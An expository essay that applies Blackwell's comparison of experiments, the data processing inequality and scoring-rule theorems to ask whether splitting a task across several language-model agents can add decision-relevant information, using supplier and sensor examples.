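# Can splitting a task across several AI agents add decision-relevant information?

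## The question and the concepts it needs

Multi-agent systems built on language models divide a task among several agents, which pass messages to one another until one of them produces the answer. An *agent* is a language model run with its own instructions and its own context (the text available to the model when it generates a reply), sometimes with tools such as a search engine. A *single-agent system* is one agent that keeps all its work in one context. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, 2026) also includes planning, memory and goals in its definition of an agent, but the separate context is the part that matters for information, because what one agent has read reaches another only if it is sent.

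Suppose a company asks such a system whether to sign a contract with a new supplier, and attaches a folder of audit reports, delivery records and a draft contract. A planner agent breaks the request into questions. A researcher agent reads the folder and writes notes on each question, a critic agent lists the weak points in the notes, and a writer agent turns the notes and criticism into a recommendation. Alternatively, a single agent could receive the same folder and plan, read, criticise and write in one context. What can the writer agent base its recommendation on that the single agent lacks?

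The four agents apparently add no information, since the notes came from the folder and the criticism came from the notes. The agents may even be the same model with four sets of instructions. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) observe in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that planner, worker, critic and reviewer often share a model family and work from overlapping documents. The writer could easily have less information than the single agent if the researcher left out a page that mattered. Yet companies that run such teams report real gains. To see how both can be true, we need to know what the agents send each other and what it means for a message to contain information.

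### Four designs and their handoffs

The supplier example is a *pipeline*, in which each agent works on what the previous one passed on. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the simplest version, prompt chaining, in which the result of one model call goes into the prompt of the next. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) describes a chain much like the one above, with a planner, a solver, a critic and a "judger" that outputs the final answer. A *handoff* is the passing of a message from one agent to the next, and pipelines differ a good deal in what it includes. In the plan-and-execute workflow of *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the second agent receives the original request along with the plan. A stricter chain passes on only the message, so later agents never receive a detail that the first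 summary omits.

In a *lead agent with workers* design, the lead agent splits up the task, writes an instruction for each worker, and reads the results. *ODSA* (2026) is a clear example. Its lead agent keeps one running conversation about the problem but never tries to solve it itself. Each worker is a fresh call to the same model, with only the problem and its assigned action in context, and it returns a candidate solution. The lead agent then issues further actions or accepts one of the candidates. Only the lead agent has the whole investigation in its context. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* reports that designs with this kind of central control were the most common in practice in 2025, but its evidence is a set of published case studies from a single framework platform.

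With *independent agents and a vote*, the agents don't communicate. Each works out its own answer to the request, and a counting rule returns the most frequent one. The rule ignores the reasoning behind the answers, so an agent that found the decisive clause in the draft contract has the same single vote as an agent that guessed. If the agents are copies of one model with one prompt, this is the same as asking a single agent several times and taking the majority answer, a technique known as self-consistency. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) therefore classes it as more sampling, and uses the term "more agents" only where at least one model call reads the output of another line of work. The ensemble in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) would count as communication under that definition, because a judge model reads the candidate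 answers and picks one.

*Debate* starts like a vote, but the agents then read each other's answers. *ARLArena* (2026), a work mostly about training agents, describes one protocol. An odd number of agents answer from the request alone. If more than half agree, the procedure stops. If not, every agent receives the request again, with the distinct answers from the previous round and the agents' reasoning, and either proposes a new answer or sides with an existing one. This can repeat up to a fixed number of rounds. Other versions assign the positions in advance. In the adversarial debate in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, one agent argues for, another argues against, and a judge decides after reading the complete transcript. A debate handoff therefore contains arguments as well as verdicts, which makes it much longer than a ballot.

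Builders also combine these designs. In the hybrid design of *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, for example, workers receive feedback from a lead agent and can also read their peers' outputs.

### What evidence is worth to a decision

$Y$ is the fact that the decision depends on, here whether the supplier is reliable, and $C$ is the evidence, here the folder. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses a signal with three possible values, which here stand for a folder that looks good, mixed or bad. A reliable supplier produces these with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an unreliable one with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Before anyone opens the folder, the supplier is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The supplier and the costs below are invented for illustration.

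The *posterior probability* is the probability of each possible $Y$ once the evidence is in, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(c)}.$$

A good-looking folder raises the probability that the supplier is reliable from 0.5 to about 0.86 (0.6/0.7). A mixed folder leaves it at 0.5.

A *loss* $\ell(a, y)$ is a number for how bad action $a$ turns out to be when the truth is $y$. Say that signing with an unreliable supplier costs 4, turning away a reliable one costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. A decision rule $\delta$ fixes an action for each state of the evidence, and the *Bayes risk* is the lowest expected loss that any rule can reach from that evidence:

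$$V(C;\ell) = \min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\delta(C), Y)\big].$$

With these losses, the best rule is to sign only if the folder looks good, which has an expected loss of 0.40. Without the folder, the best rule is never to sign, which has an expected loss of 0.50. The folder therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.10. *Decision-relevant information* is information that lowers the expected loss of the best available decision. True and interesting facts about the supplier's founders could fail to lower it at all.

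Ao and colleagues use the Bayes risk to measure how reliable a system could be at best. It is a minimum over all rules, including rules that no existing model can compute, so it describes an *ideal decision maker*, one that sees all the evidence and uses it perfectly with no limit on computation. A real agent with the folder in its context may do much worse than 0.40.

Information theory has a measure of evidence that needs no loss function. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, and it equals one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which the evidence reduces it:

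$$I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

For the supplier folder this comes to about 0.29 bits.

### Messages as garblings

Suppose the researcher agent condenses the whole folder into one word for the writer. It sends "reliable" for a good folder and "unreliable" for a bad one, and for a mixed folder it picks one of the two words at random. Call the message $M$. Its probabilities follow from those of the folder:

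$$P(m \mid y) = \sum_{c} P(m \mid c)\,P(c \mid y).$$

A message with this structure is a *garbling* of $C$. The essential feature is that $P(m \mid c)$ does not depend on $y$. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) states this for experiments in general, saying that the scrambling is independent of the state of the world. Here, the researcher used only the folder and perhaps a coin flip, and did not look at the supplier again.

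The word is a little unfair, since it suggests carelessness. A brilliant twenty-page synthesis of the folder is a garbling in the technical sense, exactly as a botched summary is. (What the model learned in training does not change this, so long as the single agent is the same model and brings the same background to the folder.) The *data processing inequality* applies to both. If $M$ is made from $C$ alone, then

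$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C).$$

The one-word message contains about 0.19 bits about the supplier, down from 0.29.

A handoff need not lose anything that matters. If the researcher had sent "good", "mixed" or "bad", the writer could have decided as well as from the full folder. That one word would have been a *sufficient message*, so a message's length is a poor guide to how much useful information was lost.

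Mutual information is an average over everything one might want to know about $Y$, but a company that has to sign or refuse cares about one decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that if one source of evidence is a garbling of another, it is never better for any decision. Whatever the available actions and losses, $V(M;\ell) \ge V(C;\ell)$. Intuitively, whoever has the folder could produce the researcher's message from it, or ignore the message and use the folder instead.

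The same paper proved the converse for two possible states. If one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence and removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

A summary is never better than the full folder, but how much worse it is can depend on the losses from each mistake. With the losses given above, a supplier described as "reliable" still has a one-in-four chance of being unreliable, so signing has an expected loss of 1, against 0.75 for refusing. The writer should therefore refuse whatever the one-word message is, and the expected loss is 0.50, the same as with no folder. The summary has no value for this decision, although it keeps two thirds of the mutual information. If both mistakes instead have a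 loss of 1, the Bayes risk is 0.25 with either the full folder or the one-word message, so the summary is as useful for the decision as the folder.

For this reason, one can't rank messages by counting bits. A garbling never has more mutual information than its source, but QuantEcon warns that when neither of two signals is a garbling of the other, the one with more mutual information can still be worse for some decision.

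Blackwell's result is also limited in that it compares a message only with all the evidence from which the message was made. With *shared evidence*, where every agent works from the same folder, a single agent has all of that evidence. With *divided evidence*, where the researcher has the audit reports and somebody else has the delivery records, no one agent does. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, treat a vote or a debate as a garbling of the agents' *pooled* private information, so a team could still do much better than any of its members.

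### Signals, use and computation

People say that a team of agents "brings more information" to a decision, and they may mean any of three things. It helps to write the expected loss of a real system as a sum. Let $E$ be all the evidence that has entered from outside and $A$ the action that the system actually takes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] = V(E;\ell) + \text{shortfall},$$

where the shortfall is the distance between the real system and the ideal decision maker.

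Only a new *outside signal* can lower $V(E;\ell)$. An outside signal is evidence from somewhere other than the agents' own messages, such as a retrieved document, a database lookup, or the result of running a program. If the researcher agent searches a court register and finds that the supplier is being sued, $E$ has grown. If it retrieves a second copy of an audit report already in the folder, it adds text to $E$ but no information, so the Bayes risk doesn't change. Ao and colleagues apply the same distinction to the critic. Rereading the draft leaves the Bayes risk unchanged, but running an executable test may lower it. A single agent could search the register too, so even a real gain of this kind is due to the search and not necessarily to the division of labour.

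The shortfall can shrink through *better use of evidence already present*. Suppose page 140 of the delivery records shows a year of missed deadlines. A single agent with the entire folder in context may fail to use page 140 in its answer. Tran and Kiela cite research on how models handle long or noisy contexts badly even when the relevant passage is there, a problem known as *context degradation*. A researcher agent that receives only the delivery records may notice the page, and its note then puts the missed deadlines at the top of the writer's context. The system has gained no new information about the supplier, and the ideal decision maker would have used page 140 from the start.

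*More computation* also reduces the shortfall. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a team of $K$ agents that talk for $T$ rounds makes roughly $KT$ model calls, while a single agent makes one. Models tend to do better with more attempts or a larger *thinking budget*, the number of tokens (word fragments) a system may use for reasoning before it answers. Communication is one way to use the extra computation, but a single agent could use the same amount for a longer chain of reasoning, or for five separate attempts and a majority vote.

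In practice, better use of the evidence and more computation occur together, because the researcher agent that concentrates on the delivery records also uses its own tokens. Separating the two effects requires comparing the team with a single agent that has the same files, tools and total number of tokens. If the team still does better, the division itself helps, most likely by arranging the evidence so that the model can use it.

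Resolving the dispute over multi-agent systems requires separating the evidence a system has from how well it uses that evidence. The theorem that dividing work over fixed evidence adds nothing concerns $V(E;\ell)$ and the ideal decision maker. A team with web search that beats a single agent without it is no counterexample, because the team has more evidence. Ao and colleagues complain that evaluations often credit better coordination for a gain when the systems also differed in tool access, retrieved documents or transcript length. The theorem also doesn't imply that a team of real models will do worse than a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who proves a version of it, states explicitly that it implies nothing about whether debate or repeated sampling performs better when both use the same number of tokens.

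## The theorem that dividing work over fixed evidence adds nothing

The theorem is Proposition 6 in the March 2026 version of the paper by Ao and colleagues. They model a multi-agent system as a graph whose nodes are agents and whose arrows are messages between them. Every agent sees a shared signal $B$, such as the folder on the supplier. Agent $v$ may also have a private signal $Z_v$, such as the result of a search that nobody else ran. Together, $B$ and the private signals make up the outside signals $E$. Everything else an agent reads comes from other agents. The last agent takes the action $A$.

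The graph must be finite and *acyclic*, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its own start. A debate in which agents answer one another over several rounds still fits the model if each turn counts as its own node. The critic in round two is then a different node from the critic in round one, so all arrows point forward in time. Any exchange that eventually stops can be modeled this way.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives a clear example of this structure. Three agents monitor a machine. All three see the same inspection result, $B$, and each also has a private sensor reading that is correct 70% of the time. The experimenters chose all the probabilities, so they can compare the agents' conclusions with the exact Bayesian answer.

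### The proof

Start with an agent that receives no messages. It has only outside signals, and perhaps some randomness, since models usually sample their replies. Write $\xi$ for all the randomness in the system. This agent's message is then a function of $E$ and $\xi$. The next agent reads that message and its own outside signals, so its message is a function of $E$ and $\xi$ too. Because the graph is acyclic, we can go on like this until we reach the last agent, whose action is

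$$A = \Pi(E, \xi).$$

The function $\Pi$ stands for the whole team, with all its prompts, roles and conversations.

The proof then needs an assumption about the randomness, namely that it has no connection with the truth once we know the evidence. In symbols, $\xi$ is independent of $Y$ given $E$. For given evidence $e$, the probability of each action is therefore the same whatever the truth is:

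$$P(A = a \mid E = e,\, Y = y) = P(A = a \mid E = e).$$

This property defines a garbling. The team's final action is a garbling of the outside signals, as are the researcher's notes in the supplier example.

Now compare the losses. Given the evidence $e$, the team's expected loss satisfies

$$\sum_a P(a \mid e) \sum_y P(y \mid e)\,\ell(a,y) \;\ge\; \min_a \sum_y P(y \mid e)\,\ell(a,y).$$

The left side is an average over the actions that the team might take, and an average is never below its smallest term. The right side is the expected loss of the ideal decision maker, who always takes the best action for $e$. Averaging both sides over all possible evidence gives Proposition 6:

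$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \ge V(E;\ell).$$

Ao and colleagues assume a bounded loss for simplicity and note that the result extends to integrable losses. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains that a garbling can't help a single decision maker in general spaces, so the evidence doesn't need to come from a finite list either.

Little of the mathematics here is new. Zhang and colleagues, who prove the same bound for votes and debates, say their novelty lies in applying the garbling theorem to multi-agent systems. The proof is simple and makes no assumption about how the agents talk, what roles they have or how many rounds they take, so it's hard to design a system that avoids the bound.

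A team of ideal agents can reach the bound $V(E;\ell)$ if messages are unlimited, because each agent can pass on everything it has read. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) argues similarly that a team of language models that transmits the full upstream context can simulate any single agent. So for ideal reasoners, a team and a single agent do equally well when handoffs are complete.

### One encoder and one decider

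Most handoffs are not complete. Theorem 7 of Ao and colleagues covers shared evidence, $E = B$, when the last agent sees only a message $M$ from a finite set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible messages. The *communication budget* is $\log|\mathcal{M}|$, so a budget of one bit allows two different messages. For any budget $C$,

$$\inf_{\text{teams within } C} \mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \;=\; \inf_{\substack{M \sim Q(\cdot \mid B)\\ \log|\mathcal{M}| \le C}} V(M;\ell),$$

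where "inf" is the lowest value that one can reach or approach. The left side is the best that any team can do, however many agents it has. The right side is the best that two agents can do, if one of them (the encoder $Q$) reads all of $B$ and writes $M$, and the other decides as well as anyone could from $M$.

A large team can't do better than the best pair of an encoder and a decider. Everything before the last agent acts as a single encoder that takes in the shared evidence and randomness and outputs $M$, and replacing the last agent with an ideal decider can't increase the loss. The best team is also at least as good as the best pair, because an encoder followed by a decider is itself a small team.

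The limit in Theorem 7 applies only to the message that reaches the last stage, however much the agents exchange beforehand. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that long chains are worse than short ones. An ideal chain could pass the whole folder along intact and summarise it once, at the end. If a real chain summarises badly at every step, the theorem accounts for the damage only through a less informative $M$.

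For the same reason, a pipeline that gives the last agent both the notes and the original folder has a much larger budget than one that gives it only the notes, and a fair comparison must account for this. In their November 2026 revision, Ao and colleagues study a case between these two, where a coordinator receives short reports and can go back to the source records, but incurs a penalty for doing so. A report can then help by directing the coordinator to the right record, even if it doesn't settle the decision.

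Theorem 7 also requires that the agents share the evidence. If the researcher has the audit reports and another agent has the delivery records, no agent can act as the encoder, because none has read everything. In a 1968 counterexample by Hans Witsenhausen, agents with private signals do best by communicating through their actions. Proposition 6 still holds with divided evidence, because $E$ includes every agent's private signals.

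### Three readings and a repair

To illustrate both results, suppose a machine has a fault with probability 1/2. Three independent sensor readings are each correct with probability 0.8, whether or not the fault is present. Repairing the machine scores 1 if it has the fault and -10 if it doesn't, and leaving it alone scores 0.

| Readings that indicate a fault | How often this happens | Probability of a fault | Expected gain from a repair |
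|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.985 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −7.80 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.015 | −9.83 |

Suppose first that someone only wants a yes/no guess about the fault. The best rule is to follow the majority, which is right with probability $0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896$. An agent that receives only the majority verdict can make the same guess, so that one bit is a sufficient message for this purpose.

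The repair decision is different. A repair pays only if the probability of a fault is above 10/11, or about 0.909. Three matching readings reach that level and two out of three don't, so an agent with the full readings repairs only when all three indicate a fault. Its expected gain is

$$0.5(0.512) - 10 \times 0.5(0.008) = 0.216.$$

An agent with only the majority bit can't tell a unanimous result from a two-to-one result. When the bit indicates a fault, the probability of a fault is 0.896, just below the threshold for repair. The agent should therefore never repair, and the value of the message is 0.

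A different single bit, recording whether all three readings indicate a fault, would have kept the entire 0.216. That bit is worse for the yes/no guess, with an accuracy of only 75.2%, so the best one-bit encoder depends on the decision. Theorem 7 implies that adding agents between the sensors and the last stage can't produce a bit that beats the best encoder for either decision.

Now let a second agent take a fourth independent reading, and let the last agent see all four. Three out of four are enough to justify a repair, because the probability of a fault is then 16/17, or about 0.941. The expected gain rises to

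$$0.5(0.8192) - 10 \times 0.5(0.0272) = 0.2736.$$

The team now does better than the ideal decision maker did with three readings, because $E$ has grown. A single agent that took the fourth reading would have gained the same 0.0576.

### What happens when an assumption fails

In the fourth reading, the assumption of *no new outside signals* fails. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists parallel external tools and sandboxed execution (running code in an isolated environment) among the ways a team can circumvent the bound. "Circumvent" is slightly too strong, because a tool result moves the bound and the team remains subject to the new one. The team can still have a real advantage over a single agent that lacks the tool or would run out of time before making all the calls.

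The assumption about *randomness* is harder to violate. Ordinary sampling noise satisfies it, since a random number generator in a data centre has no connection with the machine. But if the last agent breaks ties in favour of whichever worker replied first, and a faulty machine delays the replies, then the order of arrival depends on the fault. The team could then beat $V(E;\ell)$, because it would have a signal that isn't included in $E$. The bound holds again once we add the order of arrival to $E$.

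The theorem also assumes *a fixed goal and loss*. The inequality holds for every loss, but the team and the ideal decision maker must be judged by the same one. Suppose an agent sends the majority bit when asked for a yes/no guess, and the company then announces that needless repairs cost 10. The bit is then worthless, but a single agent that still has the readings can re-examine them. A change of goal therefore tends to hurt the team unless the agent that wrote the message can still answer questions.

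The agents may also have goals of their own. *ALIGN* (2026) models a principal, the party that wants the answer, who delegates to agents whose preferences only partly match the principal's. Each agent draws several candidate answers and submits one. For any arrangement with a single agent, some arrangement with several agents serves the principal at least as well in equilibrium, with the same total number of candidates. This is consistent with Proposition 6 because the single agent in the comparison is self-interested. If the principal could see every candidate and judge them all perfectly, delegation would add nothing. The result shows that a team can help by improving incentives, without any new information.

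The assumption that real systems violate most often is probably that there is no feedback from the environment between stages. In the model, the outside signals don't depend on what the agents do, but an agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries something else is partly choosing its own evidence. In the repair example, the fourth reading can change the decision only if exactly two of the first three indicate a fault, which happens 24% of the time. Suppose each extra reading subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome. A system that always takes the fourth reading averages 0.1736, which is worse than stopping at three. A system that takes it only when it could change the decision averages 0.2496. So feedback can help a lot, and a team that asks better questions can finish with better evidence than a single agent that had the same tools, although an ideal single agent could have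 asked those questions too.

The last assumption, *the ideal decision maker*, matters most for the argument about real systems. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that the central decision maker in this model has no capacity limit, and that their own model adds only that limit. Tran and Kiela rely on a similar idealisation when they argue for single agents from the data processing inequality. A single agent with a capacity limit may fall far short of the bound, in which case a team can do better than that agent while still falling well short of the bound.

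### Are different models different signals?

Besides evidence such as folders and sensor readings, a language model uses what it learned in training. Ao and colleagues include the knowledge of a shared base model in $B$. Four agents that run on the same model therefore have the same background knowledge, and giving one of them the role of a lawyer adds no legal knowledge that the others lack.

It is less clear whether the theorem applies when the agents use different base models. Zhang and colleagues treat each model's training data as a private signal. On that view, a mixed team has divided evidence even when every agent reads the same folder. This seems right in principle, because if one model was trained on the supplier's court filings and another wasn't, a message from the first can give the second new information.

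Shared errors offer some indirect evidence of how much models' knowledge differs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More worryingly for anyone building a diverse team, so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size where they had the data.

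*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds something similar in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally noisy forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.77 reduces the noise only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts would. These are not the newest models, but if more accurate models are also more alike, as Kim and colleagues found, the errors of stronger models may well be more correlated.

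Overlap also makes it harder to combine the models' information. Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the agents' posterior probabilities, which is exact if the agents' private information is independent given the truth and the prior is uniform. If their training data overlap, the same fact counts several times and the result is overconfident. The three machine monitors have the same problem because each agent's forecast already includes the shared inspection, so adding their log-odds counts the inspection three times. One of the pooling rules in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* corrects for this with an extra forecast based on the public evidence alone.

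A second model can still be useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to shared errors, since models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That explains the vote's poor performance, but it doesn't show that the other 14 answers contained no information. An ideal decision maker who saw all 15 answers would be right on at least 90.5% of questions, because they could always copy the best model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but this isn't an estimate of what an ideal decision maker could achieve, because matching it would require knowing which model to believe each time.

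A gain from mixing models doesn't prove that new information came in, either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a second-stage auditor on fixed evidence. An auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the judge than an auditor from the same family. The gain was largest (10.0 percentage points) in the arrangement where the auditor's and judge's errors were least similar, and smallest (3.0 points) where they were most similar. Pairing a reluctant model with a decisive one produced the difference. This pattern is tentative because the paper tested only six arrangements. Still, two models with the same knowledge could complement each other this way by using the evidence differently, which would reduce the shortfall without changing $V(E;\ell)$.

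It seems best to count a different base model as a new signal, but usually a weak one. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that mixed teams keep improving for longer than uniform teams as agents join, though returns diminish in both. Minor variations on one model add much less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), adding a second judge trained from the same base model as the first, but with a different random seed, increased the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

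### Tests, outside checks and human review

If messages among the agents can't improve on the evidence, a designer who wants better decisions can add more evidence or allow more responses. Ao and colleagues have a result on each option.

Corollary 9 is about a *verifier signal* $W$ that arrives at the last stage alongside the message $M$. For every bounded loss,

$$V((M,W);\ell) \le V(M;\ell).$$

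The inequality holds because the last agent can ignore $W$. By Blackwell's theorem, it is strict for at least one loss unless $W$ is redundant, meaning that someone who had only $M$ could have produced $W$. A critic that only rereads $M$ produces a redundant $W$, unlike one that runs a test.

In the sensor example, let $M$ be the majority bit from the first three readings and $W$ the fourth reading. Neither alone justifies a repair, since the probability of a fault is at most 0.896 given $M$ and 0.8 given $W$. When both indicate a fault, the probability is 0.972, which does justify a repair. The pair has a value of 0.2544, although each part alone has a value of zero. For the yes/no guess, $W$ adds no value to $M$, because one reading can never outweigh the majority of the other three. The qualification "at least one loss" is therefore needed, because an independent test can be useless for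 a particular decision.

A critic that returns to the three original readings can raise the value of the repair decision from 0 to 0.216, because it may discover that they were unanimous, a fact lost in the handoff. Rereading only the majority bit can't help. Even with the original readings, the critic can't exceed 0.216, which is the limit for those three readings. In a pipeline, it therefore matters a great deal whether the critic sees the sources or only the draft.

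Theorem 10 adds the option of sending a case to a human reviewer. Let $H$ be the information at the last stage, $R_a(H)$ the lowest expected loss of an automatic decision, and $R_h(H)$ the expected loss of a review, including its cost. The best achievable result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{R_a(H),\, R_h(H)\}\big].$$

The proof compares the two losses for each possible $H$ and takes the smaller. The system should therefore decide for itself when the expected loss of deciding is at most that of a review, and escalate otherwise. The reviewer may know things that the agents don't. The theorem accounts for that knowledge in $R_h(H)$ and treats review as an extra response, so $H$ stays the same.

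Suppose a technician can inspect the machine for a fee of 0.3, always finds the truth, and repairs only when necessary. If all three readings indicate a fault, an immediate repair gains 0.83, while a review gains 0.685. If two do, the automatic choice is to leave the machine alone, which gains nothing, while a review gains 0.5. If one or none does, the fee exceeds the expected benefit of a review. The best policy therefore calls the technician only when exactly two readings indicate a fault, and its value is 0.336.

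A simpler policy escalates whenever the readings disagree. This also sends the technician cases where only one reading indicates a fault, and the policy's value falls to 0.312. Sending every machine to the technician yields 0.2, which is less than the 0.216 available with no technician. Ao and colleagues therefore warn against using disagreement among agents, or a long discussion, as a trigger for review unless it indicates a high expected loss. But the threshold policy requires a good estimate of that loss, which an overconfident model may not have.

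The quality of the handoff also affects the policy. If the last stage receives only the majority bit, it can't pick out the two-to-one cases. Its best policy is then to send every machine with a majority for a fault to the technician. Half of all machines need a review, up from 24%, and the value drops from 0.336 to 0.298.

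## How much a message loses

In the sensor example, a one-bit handoff reduced the value of the repair decision from 0.216 to zero, although a different bit would have kept all of it. Theorem 8 of Ao and colleagues gives the exact size of such a loss when the last agent has to report a probability, such as that of a machine fault. The theorem applies when one agent, or a chain of agents, condenses a single body of evidence into a message. When several agents hold different evidence, the right message depends on how the pieces of evidence combine. Much of the relevant theory is decades older than language models.

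### The posterior before and after a message

A *scoring rule* $s(q,y)$ is a loss for reported probabilities. It depends on the reported distribution $q$ and on the truth $y$. The rule is *proper* if an agent whose posterior is $p$ can't lower its expected loss by reporting anything else:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,s(q,y) \;\ge\; \sum_y p(y)\,s(p,y).$$

The left side minus the right side, written $D_s(p,q)$, is the expected penalty for reporting $q$ when the correct probabilities are $p$. Like a distance, it is never negative and is zero when $q = p$, but $D_s(p,q)$ and $D_s(q,p)$ can differ.

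Let $H$ be the sender's evidence (not the entropy $H(Y)$) and let $M$ be the message. Let $\pi_H$ and $\pi_M$ be the posteriors an ideal reasoner would form from each. Because the rule is proper, these posteriors are the best reports from $H$ and $M$, so $V(H;s) = \mathbb{E}[s(\pi_H,Y)]$ and $V(M;s) = \mathbb{E}[s(\pi_M,Y)]$.

The sender wrote $M$ without looking at the world again, so a reasoner with both $H$ and $M$ would still have the posterior $\pi_H$. In each case, we can therefore treat $\pi_H$ as the correct probabilities, and the expected penalty for the receiver's report is $D_s(\pi_H,\pi_M)$. Averaging over all cases gives Theorem 8:

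$$V(M;s) - V(H;s) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_s(\pi_H,\pi_M)\big].$$

The loss from a message $M$ is the average distance between the posterior before it and the posterior after it. If the scoring rule is *strictly* proper, meaning that an honest report is the only best one, the loss is zero only when the two posteriors are always the same, which makes $M$ a sufficient message.

Two scoring rules are common. *Log loss* is $-\log q(y)$, so it is large when the report gave the truth a low probability. The distance is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the theorem becomes

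$$V(M;s_{\log}) - V(H;s_{\log}) = I(Y;H \mid M),$$

the information about $Y$ that remains in $H$ for someone who already has $M$. The *Brier score* adds up the squared errors of the reported probabilities, and its version of the theorem is

$$V(M;s_{\mathrm{Br}}) - V(H;s_{\mathrm{Br}}) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_H - \pi_M \rVert^2.$$

When the majority of the three sensor readings in the earlier example indicates a fault, the correct posterior is 0.985 if the readings are unanimous, which happens 52% of the time, and 0.80 if they split two to one. An agent that receives only the majority bit has to use the weighted average, 0.896, in both cases. The divergence is 0.092 bits in the unanimous case and 0.058 bits in the split case, averaging about 0.075 bits. The Brier score rises from 0.169 to 0.186.

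Those losses are small, yet the message is worthless for the repair decision, because even a small change in the posterior can cross the threshold for a repair. The other bit, which records whether all three readings indicate a fault, keeps the full value of the repair decision but loses about 0.30 bits, four times as much. Theorem 8 is therefore exact for an agent that reports a probability, but it can't be used to rank messages for an agent with one particular decision. The exception is a message with zero loss, which is sufficient and therefore as good as the evidence for every decision.

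The theorem also assumes a receiver that draws the correct posterior from the message. If a real model reads $M$ and reports $q$ instead, its expected score is

$$V(H;s) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_s(\pi_H,\pi_M)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_s(\pi_M,q)\big].$$

The evidence determines the first term, the message adds the second, and the reader's mistakes add the third. Under log loss, the third term has no upper limit. A reader that interprets "probably fine" as a zero probability of a fault has an infinite loss if the machine is faulty.

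### Adding up the losses in a chain

Suppose that $L$ agents pass the evidence along, and each sees only the message from the agent before it. With $M_0 = H$, the total loss under log loss is

$$V(M_L;s_{\log}) - V(M_0;s_{\log}) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} I(Y;M_{k-1} \mid M_k).$$

This follows from applying Theorem 8 to each handoff and adding the results. No term is negative, so a later agent can't recover what an earlier one lost. Squared error adds up in the same way. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, call the identity behind this a Pythagorean theorem, because the squared distances of successive steps add up to the squared distance from start to finish.

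In a chain of three handoffs, the first agent counts how many of the three readings indicate a fault and passes on the count, which loses no decision-relevant information. The second reduces the count to a majority bit and loses 0.075 bits. The third copies that bit but gets it wrong 10% of the time, which loses another 0.205 bits, nearly three times as much as the second agent lost.

A chain of a hundred agents loses no information about the fault if every agent passes on the correct count, but a single handoff can lose all of it. Suppose the sender reports only whether the readings agree with one another. The readings are unanimous 52% of the time whether or not there is a fault, so the receiver's posterior stays at 1/2 and all 0.594 bits that the readings contained about the fault are lost.

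The number of stages does matter when each one makes new errors. If five agents in a row copy the majority bit and each gets it wrong 10% of the time, the final bit is correct only 63% of the time, down from 89.6%. After ten copies the figure is 54%, barely better than chance. Ao and colleagues conclude that the number of stages, the number of roles and the length of the transcript are poor measures of communication loss, and that evaluators should measure the change in the posterior instead.

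They also conclude that if a structured message Blackwell-dominates a free-text one, meaning that the text is a garbling of the structured message, then a system that uses the text can't beat the best system that uses the structured message. For example, a form with a field for the count would dominate a note that mentions only the majority. But structure alone doesn't guarantee a better message, since a form with a single yes/no field could easily be worse than a good paragraph.

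### When exchanging probabilities is enough

With divided evidence, no single agent can compute $\pi_H$, because none has all of $H$. Could each agent just report its own probability and let somebody combine them? Theorem 8 can answer this if $H$ stands for everybody's evidence together and $M$ for the full set of reports. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* takes this approach. Let $S$ be the shared evidence, $U$ all the private evidence, and $P$ the list of the agents' probabilities, each of them exactly right for what that agent has seen. The *reporting loss* is

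$$\Delta_P = I(Y;U \mid S,P).$$

Any loss here comes from the format, since the agents have made no errors.

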